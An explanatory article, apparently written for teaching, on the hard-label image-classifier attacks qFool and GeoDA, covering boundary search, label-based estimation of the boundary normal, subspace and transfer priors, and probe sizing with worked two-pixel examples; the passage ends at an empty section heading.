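# Hard-label attacks that treat the decision boundary as flat: qFool and GeoDA

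## What does a hard-label attacker see, and why would a flat boundary help?

qFool and GeoDA are algorithms for fooling an image classifier, a program that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. Both look for an adversarial example: an image that a person can barely tell from the original, but to which the classifier gives a different label. In *A Geometry-Inspired Decision-Based Attack* (2019), Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard introduced qFool, and Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*, followed with a more general method. Both papers assume that the attacker learns nothing about the classifier except the label it returns for each image. They also assume that close to an image, the surface where the label changes is almost flat.

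Vision networks are easy to fool in this way. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes how VGG-19, a standard network, might label a photograph a tiger cat and then, after slight changes to the pixels, label it a bus. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) measured how slight the changes can be. For GoogLeNet, another standard network, the label-changing perturbations it found averaged about 0.19% of the size of the image, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values.

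### What the attacker sees

Researchers sort attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which give the directions in which the network's outputs change fastest. In a score-based (or soft-label) attack, the attacker sees only the network's outputs, including a confidence score for each class. In a transfer attack, the attacker finds inputs that fool a substitute network they control, hoping the same inputs will also fool the target.

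In the hard-label setting, which many papers call decision-based, the attacker submits an image and sees only the predicted class. *GuidedRay* (2026) lists what stays hidden: the architecture, the parameters, the gradients, the raw scores, the confidences and the training data. A query is one submitted image and the label returned for it, and the query budget is the total number of queries the attacker may make.

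The usual reason for studying such a limited attacker is realism. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that commercial services deliberately withhold confidence scores, both for privacy and because phones have limited computing resources. Some services do this, but others don't. When Brendel and colleagues attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, the service returned confidence scores, and they had to hide the scores from their own algorithm to make the test a hard-label one.

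A second, seemingly stronger reason is that a defender can make the gradients useless to an attacker without moving the surface where the label changes. Defensive distillation, a training method that makes the gradients vanish, once appeared to cut the success of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Brendel and colleagues' label-only attack still found adversarial examples for distilled networks on two small benchmarks. The median squared perturbation rose only from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on handwritten digits. It roughly doubled on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but stayed tiny.

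A hard-label attacker needs many queries because each one reveals so little. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) say in *HopSkipJumpAttack* that the number of queries directly determines how serious a threat a decision-based attack poses. Queries take time and money, and Rahmati and colleagues add that a service may block a client who sends too many.

### Finding a point on the boundary

An image can be treated as a point in a space with one coordinate per pixel value. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so its space has d = 150,528 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class, and the decision boundary is the surface on which the predicted class changes. For networks built from ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged), this surface consists of flat pieces. *Algebraic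 Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) credits Carlini and colleagues with observing that the surface bends exactly where a single unit switches on or off.

A hard-label attacker cannot see the boundary, but can notice when two images fall on opposite sides of it. That is enough to find a boundary point. The attacker needs one correctly classified image x and one misclassified image, which can be very ugly. To get the second, qFool adds random noise to x until the label changes. (If the attacker wants one specific wrong label, in what the field calls a targeted attack, noise will almost never do it, and the attacker starts from a real image of that class instead. GeoDA is untargeted; qFool comes in both versions.)

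The label must change somewhere on the straight line between the two images, because one end has the right label and the other a wrong one. The attacker queries the midpoint. If its label is right, the label changes in the half towards the misclassified image; if it is wrong, the label changes in the half towards x. The attacker repeats this on that half, so each query halves the interval.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with values (a, b), and the classifier gives the right label whenever 3a + 4b is below 17. The original image is (1, 1), and the attacker has found a misclassified image, (9, 1). Binary search along the line between them goes as follows, though the attacker sees only the column of labels.

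| Query | Point | 3a + 4b | Label | Interval left for a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 1) | 19 | wrong | 1 to 5 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 13 | right | 3 to 5 |
| 3 | (4, 1) | 16 | right | 4 to 5 |
| 4 | (4.5, 1) | 17.5 | wrong | 4 to 4.5 |
| 5 | (4.25, 1) | 16.75 | right | 4.25 to 4.5 |
| 6 | (4.375, 1) | 17.125 | wrong | 4.25 to 4.375 |

The true crossing is at a = 4.333. After six queries the attacker keeps the misclassified end, (4.375, 1), as the boundary point x_B, with an error of about 0.04.

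The number of queries depends on the tolerance and hardly at all on the size of the image. Ten queries narrow the interval by a factor of 1,024. The strictest stopping rule in common use comes from HopSkipJump, a 2019 hard-label attack. According to *PopSkipJump* (2021), it stops the search when the remaining interval is d^(−3/2) times the distance to the original image. For d = 150,528 that is one part in 58 million, which takes only 26 queries. Hard-label attacks typically have budgets of thousands of queries, so finding a boundary point uses a small fraction of them. If the line leaves the correct region, re-enters it and leaves again, the search finds one of the crossings, but not necessarily the nearest.

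### The shortest way across

A boundary point found from random noise is a poor adversarial example, because it is much farther from x than it has to be. What the attacker wants is the smallest change v that alters the label:

minimise ‖v‖ subject to label(x + v) ≠ label(x).

Here ‖v‖ is the size of the change. Rahmati and colleagues note that the problem is hard in general. The constraint involves a surface of unknown shape in 150,528 dimensions, and the attacker can test only one point at a time.

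The flatness assumption makes it easy. Replace the boundary near x by a hyperplane, the flat surface of points that satisfy one linear equation (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). A hyperplane is fixed by one point on it and one direction perpendicular to it. The point is x_B. The direction is the normal vector w, which has length 1 and points into the wrong-class region. The problem becomes:

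minimise ‖v‖ subject to w · (x + v) = w · x_B.

This is the linearised problem with Euclidean length. The constraint is w · v = r, where r = w · (x_B − x) is fixed. Since w has length 1, w · v = ‖v‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between v and w. So ‖v‖ = r / cos θ, which is smallest when θ is zero. The shortest v that reaches the boundary is therefore r w, which points along the normal and has length r.

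In the two-pixel example, the boundary is the line 3a + 4b = 17. Its unit normal w is (3, 4) divided by its length 5, which gives (0.6, 0.8). The exact crossing point is (4.333, 1), so r = 0.6 × 3.333 = 2. The best change is therefore 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which takes the image to (2.2, 2.6). This point is on the boundary because 3 × 2.2 + 4 × 2.6 = 17. The attacker started with a boundary point 3.33 from the image and ends with one at distance 2.

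The attacker does not need the formula for r, because once w is known, another binary search from x along w finds the distance. The direction w is therefore the only unknown the attacker still has to find.

By the formula ‖v‖ = r / cos θ, an error of 10 degrees in that direction makes the perturbation 1.5% longer than necessary, an error of 30 degrees makes it 15% longer, and an error of 60 degrees doubles its length. Moderate errors therefore add fairly little length, which helps an attacker who must work from rough estimates.

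Nearly everything the attacker can gain comes from knowing w, because in high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given vector, with a cosine of around 1/√d. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that when the boundary is flat enough, an image must move about √d times as far in a random direction as in the best one, up to a constant factor. For d = 150,528, √d is 388. Applied to the GoogLeNet figure above, this would mean random noise about three quarters as large as the image, compared with a well-aimed change of 0.19%.

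The attacker needs the normal w at the boundary point nearest to x, but doesn't know where that point is. Labels only help the attacker estimate w at boundary points already found, such as x_B. On a hyperplane the normal is the same everywhere, so an estimate at x_B is enough. The qFool paper argues that if the boundary is flat enough, the direction estimated at a convenient neighbouring point will also serve for the nearest one.

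### Curvature and norms

Real boundaries bend, so "flat enough" needs a measure. At each boundary point, Fawzi and colleagues find the largest ball in each of the two regions that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and keep the smaller radius. The smallest such radius over the whole boundary is R, and the curvature is κ = 1/R. A hyperplane has zero curvature because balls of any size fit on both sides, while a sphere of radius R has curvature 1/R.

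Curvature matters more the farther the attacker's boundary point is from the nearest one. Suppose the boundary in the two-pixel example is an arc of a circle that still touches the nearest point, (2.2, 2.6), in the same direction as before. The attacker's boundary point lies 2.67 units off to the side. If the circle has a radius of 100, the normal there differs from the one the attacker wants by a negligible 1.5 degrees. With a radius of 5, the difference is 32 degrees.

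The GeoDA paper relies on two measures of curvature. Its convergence theorem uses κ as just defined, which is a worst case. Its motivation is that the *mean* curvature of the boundary, averaged over all perpendicular directions along it, is small near images. With 150,527 such directions, the two measures can differ greatly. If ten directions had a curvature of 1 and the rest were flat, the mean would be below 0.0001 while κ would be at least 1.

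"Smallest change" needs a definition too, and there are three in common use:

- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length used so far.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and favours changing few pixels.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, and favours changing many pixels by a little.

The perturbation v = (1.2, 1.6) has L2 norm 2, L1 norm 2.8 and L∞ norm 1.6. This perpendicular step is the smallest only under L2. Under L1, leaving the first pixel alone and raising the second by 2.5 also reaches the boundary, with a norm of 2.5 instead of 2.8. The attacker can compute this step from w too, so the task is still to find w.

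### Two ancestors

The geometry comes from DeepFool, a white-box attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. For a linear classifier, DeepFool uses the projection above. For a neural network, it treats the network as linear around the current point, uses the gradient to find the hyperplane, and moves the image onto it. If the label has not changed, it linearises again at the new point and repeats. Finally, it stretches the total perturbation by 2% to push the image over the boundary. With many classes, there is one hyperplane per rival class, and DeepFool computes the distance to each and moves towards the nearest. A hard-label attacker cannot do this, so its x_B lies on the boundary of whichever class the search line ran into.

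DeepFool takes very little compute. On ResNet-50, Brendel and colleagues counted about 7 forward passes (predictions) and 37 backward passes (gradients) per image. But every step depends on gradients.

Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack, the label-only predecessor of qFool and GeoDA, in the same paper. It starts from a misclassified image of pure noise and takes small random steps. Each step moves the image sideways, keeping its distance to the original image the same, and then slightly towards the original. The attack keeps a step only if the label is still wrong. Over many steps the image drifts along the boundary and closer to the original.

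The Boundary Attack also uses flatness, but only to set its step size. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of a step, about half of the random sideways moves should stay on the wrong side. When far fewer do, the attack shortens its steps. Brendel and colleagues noted that the boundary typically gets flatter as the attack approaches the original image.

In the end the Boundary Attack finds perturbations about as small as the white-box attacks do. On ResNet-50 its median squared perturbation per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, against 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool. It took 1.2 million forward passes to get there. Chen and colleagues point to one source of the waste, the steps that the attack tries and then throws away. Stopping early is possible, and Brendel and colleagues stress that imperceptible perturbations come much sooner than full convergence. But the cost of a tight budget is steep: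 when Liu and colleagues cut the Boundary Attack off at about 10,000 queries for the qFool paper, its error on ResNet-50 was 1.15 × 10⁻³, some ten thousand times the converged value. (The two papers used different images, so only the order of magnitude means much.)

qFool and GeoDA combine the two ancestors. They take from DeepFool the idea of moving the image along the normal of a locally flat boundary, and from the Boundary Attack the restriction to labels. Where DeepFool computes a gradient, they query many slightly perturbed copies of x_B and average the perturbations according to the labels that come back. They then return to the original image and search along the estimated normal for a new and closer boundary point, from which they can start again. Later attacks have kept parts of this recipe. SurFree, which *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election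 Systems* (2026) uses as a test of ballot-reading models, also treats the boundary as a hyperplane, and the attack in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still estimates a normal from the labels of random probes.

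## How do label queries reveal the direction of the boundary?

After the binary search, the attacker has a boundary point x_B and must estimate the normal w there from labels alone. If the attacker adds a small random noise vector η to x_B and the classifier misclassifies the result, η points at least slightly into the wrong-class region. If the classifier is still correct, η points slightly out of that region and −η points into it. In 150,528 dimensions, one such vector gives almost no information about w, so qFool and GeoDA average many of them, flipping signs where needed so that each points into the wrong-class region.

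Each noisy copy x_B + η is a probe. Both papers use the same procedure:

1. Draw N random noise vectors η₁, …, η_N, centred on zero.
2. Query x_B + η_i for each of them.
3. Set z_i = +1 if the label is wrong and z_i = −1 if it is right.
4. Add up the vectors z_i η_i and divide the sum by its own length.

The result is the estimated normal:

ŵ = Σ z_i η_i / ‖Σ z_i η_i‖

qFool uses noise vectors that all have the same length, while GeoDA draws them from a Gaussian (normal) distribution. This difference hardly matters in high dimensions, because Gaussian vectors have almost equal lengths. For d = 150,528, the lengths vary by about 0.2%. HopSkipJump uses the same average with equal-length noise. *PopSkipJump*, which adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers with random outputs, switches to Gaussian noise and reports no practical difference.

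In the two-pixel example, the boundary is the line 3a + 4b = 17 and its normal is (0.6, 0.8). The attacker sends six probes around x_B = (4.375, 1). The last two columns split each signed vector zη into a part along the normal w and a part along the boundary. The attacker cannot compute this split.

| Noise η | 3a + 4b at the probe | Label | zη | Part along w | Part along the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
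| (0.10, 0.03) | 17.545 | wrong | (0.10, 0.03) | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| (−0.05, 0.12) | 17.455 | wrong | (−0.05, 0.12) | 0.066 | −0.112 |
| (0.08, −0.11) | 16.925 | right | (−0.08, 0.11) | 0.040 | −0.130 |
| (−0.14, −0.02) | 16.625 | right | (0.14, 0.02) | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| (0.02, 0.09) | 17.545 | wrong | (0.02, 0.09) | 0.084 | −0.038 |
| (−0.06, −0.07) | 16.665 | right | (0.06, 0.07) | 0.092 | 0.006 |

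The signed vectors add up to (0.19, 0.44). Dividing the sum by its length, 0.479, gives ŵ = (0.40, 0.92), which is 13.5 degrees away from the true normal. A search from the original image along ŵ reaches the boundary at distance 2.06, compared with the minimum distance of 2.

### Why the parts along the boundary cancel

In the table, every entry in the "along w" column is positive, while the entries in the last column have mixed signs. This happens on any flat boundary. Write each noise vector as

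η = s w + u,

where s = w · η is the part perpendicular to the boundary and u is the part along it. If x_B lies exactly on a hyperplane, moving along the hyperplane never changes the label, so the label depends only on the sign of s. Multiplying by z, which is that same sign, gives

z η = |s| w + z u.

The first part is never negative, so it adds up over the probes. The label does not depend on u, so z u is as likely to point one way along the boundary as the opposite way, and its average shrinks towards zero as N grows.

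How fast it shrinks determines how good the estimate is. Measure everything in units of the noise's standard deviation per coordinate. The average of |s| for a Gaussian is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the averaged vector has a component of about 0.80 along w. Along the boundary there are d − 1 directions. In each of them the average of N random numbers of typical size 1 has a typical size of 1/√N. By Pythagoras, these d − 1 small errors combine into one vector of length √((d − 1)/N). The averaged vector is therefore the long side of a right triangle with sides 0.80 and about √(d/N), and its cosine with the true normal is

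cos θ ≈ 0.80 / √(0.64 + d/N).

*PopSkipJump* gives this formula in the equivalent form 1/√(1 + (d − 1)/(Nα²)), where α = √(2/π) if the classifier always returns the same label for the same image. The paper proves it in the limit where N and d grow at a fixed ratio, and compares it with averages over simulated draws for smaller N and d.

Since the perturbation has length r / cos θ, the formula also gives the distance the attacker has to travel on a perfectly flat boundary. For d = 150,528:

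| Probes N | cos θ | Angle from the true normal | Distance ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 86° | 15 |
| 5,000 | 0.14 | 82° | 6.9 |
| 20,000 | 0.28 | 74° | 3.6 |
| 79,000 | 0.50 | 60° | 2.0 |
| 709,000 | 0.87 | 30° | 1.15 |

These estimates are poor, with errors of 74 to 86 degrees at realistic query budgets. Moderate errors in direction would add little to the distance needed to reach the boundary, but errors this large add a lot. Even so, 1,000 labels reduce that distance to 15 times the minimum, compared with about 388 times for a random direction.

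When N is much smaller than d, the cosine is roughly 0.80 √(N/d). Halving the distance therefore takes four times as many probes, and an image with twice as many pixels needs twice as many probes for the same accuracy. The cosine depends on d because the normal has d unknown coordinates (150,528 here), and each query gives the estimator only one of two answers, right or wrong.

Averaging tolerates unreliable labels well. If the classifier flips a fraction ε of its answers at random, the component along w shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε, and the errors along the boundary stay the same size. With 5% of labels flipped, the attacker needs about 23% more probes to reach the same cosine. The binary search is much more fragile, because one wrong answer permanently confines it to the wrong half of the interval. In *PopSkipJump*'s experiments on handwritten digits, replacing 5% of the labels at random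 raised HopSkipJump's median perturbation from 0.006 to 0.022. Most of that increase probably came from the search, not the estimator.

### What GeoDA guarantees about the error

Rahmati and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds for a limited number of queries, because the central limit theorem describes only what happens as the number grows without bound. Their Lemma 2 covers the average before normalisation, μ̄_N, and its expected value, μ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

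‖μ̄_N − μ‖ ≤ √(Tr(R)/N) + √(2 λ_max log(1/δ)/N).

R is the covariance matrix of the signed noise vectors. It describes how much they vary in each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. Its trace, Tr(R), is the sum of the variances over all coordinates, and λ_max is the largest variance in any direction.

Suppose the noise has variance 1. Flipping the vectors makes their component along w always positive, which cuts its variance from 1 to 0.36. The other d − 1 directions keep a variance of 1, so the trace is d − 0.64. The trace term is therefore essentially √(d/N), the same length as in the triangle above, and it makes the guarantee depend on the number of pixels.

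Raising the confidence level increases the bound only through the λ_max term, which is small. At 95% confidence it contributes 2.4/√N, compared with 388/√N from the trace. The proof in the supplement by Rahmati and colleagues mistakenly bounds λ_max by 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, although every direction along the boundary has a variance of 1. Replacing 0.36 with 1 changes the whole bound by well under 1%.

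A more serious limitation is that the guarantee is weak at the budgets attackers actually have. At 1,000 queries it allows an error of length 12.3, while μ has a length of 0.80. The bound does not drop below 0.80 until N reaches about 240,000. With fewer queries, Lemma 2 does not rule out an estimate that points away from the wrong-class region. In practice that is very unlikely, because nearly all of the error lies along the boundary, at right angles to w, where it makes the estimate less accurate but does not reverse it. The cosine formula is a better guide to how an attack will perform because it takes the direction of the error into account, while Lemma 2 limits only its length.

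### Noise that favours some directions

So far the noise has had the same strength in every direction. GeoDA also lets the attacker draw η from a Gaussian with any covariance matrix Σ, to send more probes in directions that look promising. Lemma 1 of the GeoDA paper gives the limit of the signed average in this case, using a short derivation of the mean of a Gaussian cut in half by a hyperplane.

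Let s = w · η again. It is a Gaussian number with variance γ² = w · Σw. When two quantities are jointly Gaussian, the expected value of one is proportional to the observed value of the other, and here

E[η | s] = (Σw / γ²) s.

A probe gets a wrong label when s is positive. Over the positive half of its distribution, s averages 0.80 γ. Substituting this gives the mean of the noise vectors that produce wrong labels:

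μ = 0.80 Σw / γ.

The noise vectors that produce right labels are the mirror image, with mean −μ, so flipping them gives the same mean. (Lemma 1 prints the result as 0.80 Σw, without dividing by γ. That changes the length of μ and leaves its direction alone, and the attack uses only the direction.)

The estimate therefore converges to the direction of Σw. If Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning the noise is independent and equally strong in every coordinate, Σw points in the same direction as w. For any other Σ, it points in a different direction unless w is an eigenvector of Σ. If the attacker in the two-pixel example doubles the standard deviation of the noise on the first pixel, Σ has variances 4 and 1, and Σw = (4 × 0.6, 1 × 0.8) = (2.4, 0.8). This is 35 degrees away from w = (0.6, 0.8), and more queries will not remove the error.

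Rahmati and colleagues point out that w can be recovered from μ if Σ has full rank, meaning that it puts some noise in every direction. The attacker would multiply the average by the inverse of Σ. GeoDA instead normalises the average directly. This leaves an error that more queries cannot remove, but it reduces the random error, which is by far the larger problem when d/N is 150 or even 7.5. The choice of Σ is thus a guess, made before any query, about where w is likely to point. The paper calls such guesses priors and uses two.

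### Low image frequencies

The first prior is that w consists mostly of smooth patterns. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, writes an image as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies are broad, gradual changes in brightness and colour, and high frequencies are fine texture. The attacker picks m low-frequency waves s₁, …, s_m, each of length 1 and all perpendicular to one another, with m much smaller than d, and sets

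Σ = (1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ sᵢᵀ.

Every noise vector is then a random mixture of these m waves, so this Σ does not have full rank. The product Σw is, up to scale, the projection of w onto the m chosen directions, which removes any part of w outside them.

Liu and colleagues, who also offer a subspace version of qFool, explain the benefit by symmetry. A limited number of noise vectors spreads more evenly around the normal in a small space than in a large one, so the unwanted components cancel better. The triangle argument makes this exact. Probes in a subspace produce errors in only m − 1 directions instead of d − 1, but they can find only the part of w that lies in the subspace. If ρ is the length of that part (w itself has length 1), then

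cos θ ≈ ρ × 0.80 / √(0.64 + m/N).

*QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proves a closely related result for a hard-label attack built on HopSkipJump. If the probes are at right angles to one another, the expected cosine is at most c ρ √(N/m), with c between 0.64 and 1. For a random subspace, ρ is about √(m/d), which cancels the gain from having fewer dimensions. The subspace therefore helps only if it contains more of w than a random subspace of the same size would.

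In their experiments on ImageNet, a subspace one sixteenth the size of the full space reached ρ = 0.5, whereas a random subspace of that size would have reached 0.25. They put the cosine for 100 queries at about 0.02 in the full space and about 0.06 in the subspace. The second figure is higher than their own formula gives, which is at most 0.052 for m = 9,408 and ρ = 0.5, and 0.041 with c = 0.80, the value for large m. With 0.041, the subspace doubles the cosine, which would take four times as many queries in the full space.

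This gain is limited because with ρ = 0.5 the cosine can never exceed 0.5, so on a flat boundary the perturbation stays at least twice as long as necessary. For the same m and ρ, the formula gives a perturbation 7.9 times the minimum distance with 1,000 probes in the subspace, compared with 15 times in the full space. With 20,000 probes, the ratios are 2.6 and 3.6. Beyond about 59,000 probes, the full space gives the shorter perturbation.

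GeoDA's results follow this pattern. On ResNet-50, with 350 ImageNet images, Rahmati and colleagues found that the DCT prior shortened the L2 perturbation by roughly 27%. The subspace version's median perturbation was 31% shorter than the full-space version's at 1,000 queries, 25% shorter at 5,000 and only 5% shorter at 20,000. The query counts are less certain than the percentages, since an appendix table lists the same full-space medians under 500, 2,000 and 10,000 queries. GeoDA also divides its queries among several rounds, so the single-estimate formula can explain why the advantage shrinks but can't predict how large it is.

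Low frequencies are only one possible choice of subspace. Li and colleagues also tried small random images enlarged by interpolation, which again gives smooth noise. They built a third subspace from other networks by computing the gradients of a reference model on many images and keeping the directions in which those gradients varied most. They conjectured that the ranking of the three depends on the dataset, the smoothness of the model and the goal of the attack.

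### A direction borrowed from another model

The second prior relies on transfer between networks. An attacker with full access to some other model can compute the normal to that model's boundary near the same image. Call this direction g, with length 1. GeoDA sets

Σ = β I + (1 − β) g gᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and β is between 0 and 1. By Lemma 1 the signed average then points along β w + (1 − β)(g · w) g, which mixes the true normal with the borrowed direction. A larger β means more trust in the labels, and a smaller β means more trust in g. Rahmati and colleagues took g from DeepFool on ResNet-34 and attacked ResNet-50. They report that the prior improved the estimate significantly, without giving a percentage as they do for the DCT prior.

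How much the attacker gains depends on how well g matches w. By the cosine formula, a borrowed direction with a cosine of 0.3 to the true normal is as good as about 23,000 full-space probes. The setting of β matters too, and its scale is misleading in high dimensions. At β = 0.5 the noise has twice the variance along g that it has in any other direction, which sounds like a strong preference. But there are 150,527 other directions, and they still account for almost all of the noise. For a g with cosine 0.3 and 1,000 probes, the estimate's cosine is:

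| β | 1 (no prior) | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos θ | 0.065 | 0.068 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

An attacker who trusts g therefore has to choose a β close to zero. As β goes to zero, the estimate becomes g, and the labels determine only whether to move forwards or backwards along it.

*GeoDA* suggests using the same formula with g taken from the previous round, so that the attack reuses information from earlier queries. Other attacks use a second model. According to *HopSkipJumpAttack*, the Biased Boundary Attack of Brunner and colleagues mixes low-frequency noise with the gradient of a substitute model. It needs far fewer queries than the original Boundary Attack, but only if the substitute is similar enough to the target model. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) combines a direction computed from labels with one from a white-box attack on a surrogate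 model.

Priors reduce the number of queries needed to estimate the normal, but in their 2026 paper on hard-label attacks, Liu and colleagues still describe the large number required as the main weakness of this whole family of methods.

### How large should the probes be?

The derivations above assume that x_B lies exactly on the boundary and that the boundary is flat across the whole cloud of probes, but both hold only approximately. A binary search stops a short distance from the boundary, and GeoDA keeps the endpoint on the wrong-class side. If the noise is much smaller than that distance, every probe stays on the wrong-class side, so every z is +1 and the estimate is just an average of random noise.

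Rahmati and colleagues queried a random boundary point of an image classifier 1,000 times with Gaussian noise added, and repeated this for different noise variances. With very small noise, none of the probes got the right label. With very large noise, none did either, because that much noise ruins the image whichever way it points. The labels split only at noise levels between these extremes, so GeoDA picks the level at which about half of the probes get the right label.

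Probes that are too small make the estimated direction less accurate. Let b be the distance from x_B to the boundary, measured in standard deviations of the noise. A probe gets a wrong label whenever s > −b, and the average of z s over a Gaussian is 0.80 exp(−b²/2). The useful part of the average therefore shrinks by the factor exp(−b²/2) while the errors along the boundary stay the same size, so the attacker needs exp(b²) times as many probes to reach the same cosine.

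| Offset b | Probes with the right label | Useful part remaining | Probes needed | Probes needed after subtracting the mean label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 31% | 88% | 1.3× | 1.1× |
| 1 | 16% | 61% | 2.7× | 1.5× |
| 2 | 2.3% | 14% | 55× | 4.9× |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.1% | 8,100× | 44× |

In the two-pixel example, x_B is 0.025 from the boundary and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so b is about 0.25 and the loss is 3%. If the standard deviation were 0.005, b would be 5, and fewer than one probe in a million would cross the boundary.

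*PopSkipJump* gives the same exponential factor, but the exponent in its main text multiplies the offset by the probe size. The proof in its appendix divides the offset by the probe size, which is correct because a fixed offset matters less when the probes are larger.

The last column shows the effect of a correction from *HopSkipJumpAttack*. When most probes get the same label, most of the z values are +1, so the average contains a lot of the plain mean of the noise, which is useless. Chen and colleagues subtract the average label from each z before weighting the noise vectors. This leaves the useful part unchanged, and they prove that it lowers the variance whenever the average label differs from zero by more than roughly 1/√N. At b = 1 the correction nearly halves the number of probes needed. At b = 3 it removes the need for more than 99% of them, but the remaining number is still 44 times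 the normal one, which is too many.

HopSkipJump also chooses its search tolerance and probe size together. The binary search stops within d^(−3/2) times the distance to the original image, and each probe has a length of 1/d times that distance. Because this length is spread over d coordinates, the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of d^(−3/2) times the distance, which equals the search tolerance. So b is at most 1, and the offset increases the number of probes needed by a factor of at most 2.7.

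The drawback of this recipe is that its probes are tiny. At a distance of 10 from the original image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, each pixel changes by about 0.0000002. A service that accepts only ordinary image files, whose pixel values come in steps of 1/255, would round this change away. However, *PopSkipJump* reports that HopSkipJump performs about equally well on deterministic networks when the probes are several orders of magnitude larger, as long as the search tolerance grows with them. The curvature of the boundary limits how large the probes can be, because large probes reach places where the hyperplane no longer approximates the boundary well.

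qFool and GeoDA both rely on keeping the labels evenly split, rather than subtracting the mean label in their estimator formulas. qFool keeps the split even by adjusting the length of its noise vectors between rounds.

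## How does qFool turn the estimate into an adversarial image?

The estimated normal is only a direction. To get an adversarial image from it, untargeted qFool returns to the original image x and moves along that direction until the label changes. One round has three steps:

1. Find a starting point P on the boundary. In the first round the attacker gets it from random noise and a binary search.
2. Estimate the normal at P from the labels of random probes, as described above. Call the estimate ŵ.
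3. Run a binary search from x along ŵ for the point where the label changes.

The point from step 3 is the round's adversarial image. It also becomes P for the next round, so that round needs no new random start.

The search in step 3 starts from x because P is already on the boundary, and moving from P along ŵ would only lead deeper into the wrong-class region. The shortest path from x to a hyperplane runs along the normal, and P is only where the attacker estimated that normal. In the two-pixel example, this search cut the distance from 3.38 to 2.06.

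### Where flatness comes in

qFool assumes that the normal at P is nearly the same as at the boundary point nearest to x. Liu and colleagues base this on the finding of Fawzi and colleagues that the boundary curves little near adversarial examples, so that neighbouring boundary points have similar normals.

In the first round, P is far from the original image. Random noise has to be hundreds of times longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation to cross a nearly flat boundary in 150,528 dimensions, so the flatness assumption has to hold roughly over that whole distance. If the normal at P is 30 degrees off, the useful part of the estimate shrinks by only 13%, which is small next to the random error from a few thousand labels.

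Step 3 also needs a flat boundary. Because ŵ is mostly random error, a search along it moves mostly sideways, and it reaches the boundary where the formulas predict only if the boundary stays flat that far out. Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023), who designed the later attack *CGBA* for curved boundaries, point out that the search may miss the wrong-class region if that region is narrow.

Repeating the round corrects for moderate curvature. Suppose the boundary in the two-pixel example is an arc of radius 5 that bends away from the original image and has the same nearest point, at distance 2. The attacker starts from a boundary point 2.67 units to the side of that nearest point and 3.85 units from the image, and measures the normal perfectly in every round.

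| Round | Distance of P from the image | Error in the direction | Distance after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.85 | 32° | 2.60 |
| 2 | 2.60 | 16° | 2.12 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 7° | 2.02 |

If the boundary were perfectly flat, splitting the probes into several rounds would make the result worse, because each qFool estimate ignores the labels from earlier rounds. In 150,528 dimensions, five rounds of 100 probes would leave the attacker at about 49 times the minimum distance, while a single round of 500 would reach about 22 times. An extra round helps only if the gain from its better starting point exceeds the loss from discarding the old labels.

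### How many queries go into a round

qFool sets the number of probes in each round as the attack runs. The attacker starts a round with a small batch of probes, estimates the normal, searches along it and records the distance. The attacker then adds another batch at the same P, estimates the normal again from all the probes of the round, and searches again. The attacker repeats this until the gain per query falls below a preset threshold, then moves to the new P. The attack stops when the query budget runs out.

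The flat-boundary formula from the previous section shows how quickly the gains fall. The batch size of 100 is only an example, since Liu and colleagues do not report the size they used.

| Probes so far in the round | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ÷ minimum | 49 | 34 | 28 | 24 | 22 |
| Saved by the latest batch | – | 14 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

The stopping condition in the published pseudocode does not match this description. It uses distances from P, whereas the text uses the size of the perturbation, and its inequality is reversed. Taken literally, it ends every round after one batch, because the earlier point in the comparison is still P, at distance zero. The reported query counts show that the rounds ran much longer, so the text is the better guide for reimplementing the attack.

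The rule is greedy. The attacker looks at the gain from the latest batch and never at how much of the budget is left. (GeoDA replaces this rule with a formula that fixes the split in advance.)

With 10,000 queries on each of 250 images, the rule never produced more than four rounds, and more than 30% of the images needed only two. Whatever the number of rounds, most of the queries went into the last one. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the logic is sound, because the early rounds use few queries to bring P closer to the image, where the boundary is flatter, and most of the queries are then spent on an estimate there. That is plausible, but the split is what their rule produced, and they did not test it against any other.

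The last round also has to be large because the final image depends only on the last estimate. The published algorithm returns the point from that round without checking whether an earlier round found a closer one. If the budget ran out just after a new round had begun, the attack could return a worse image than it already had.

### How long the probes are

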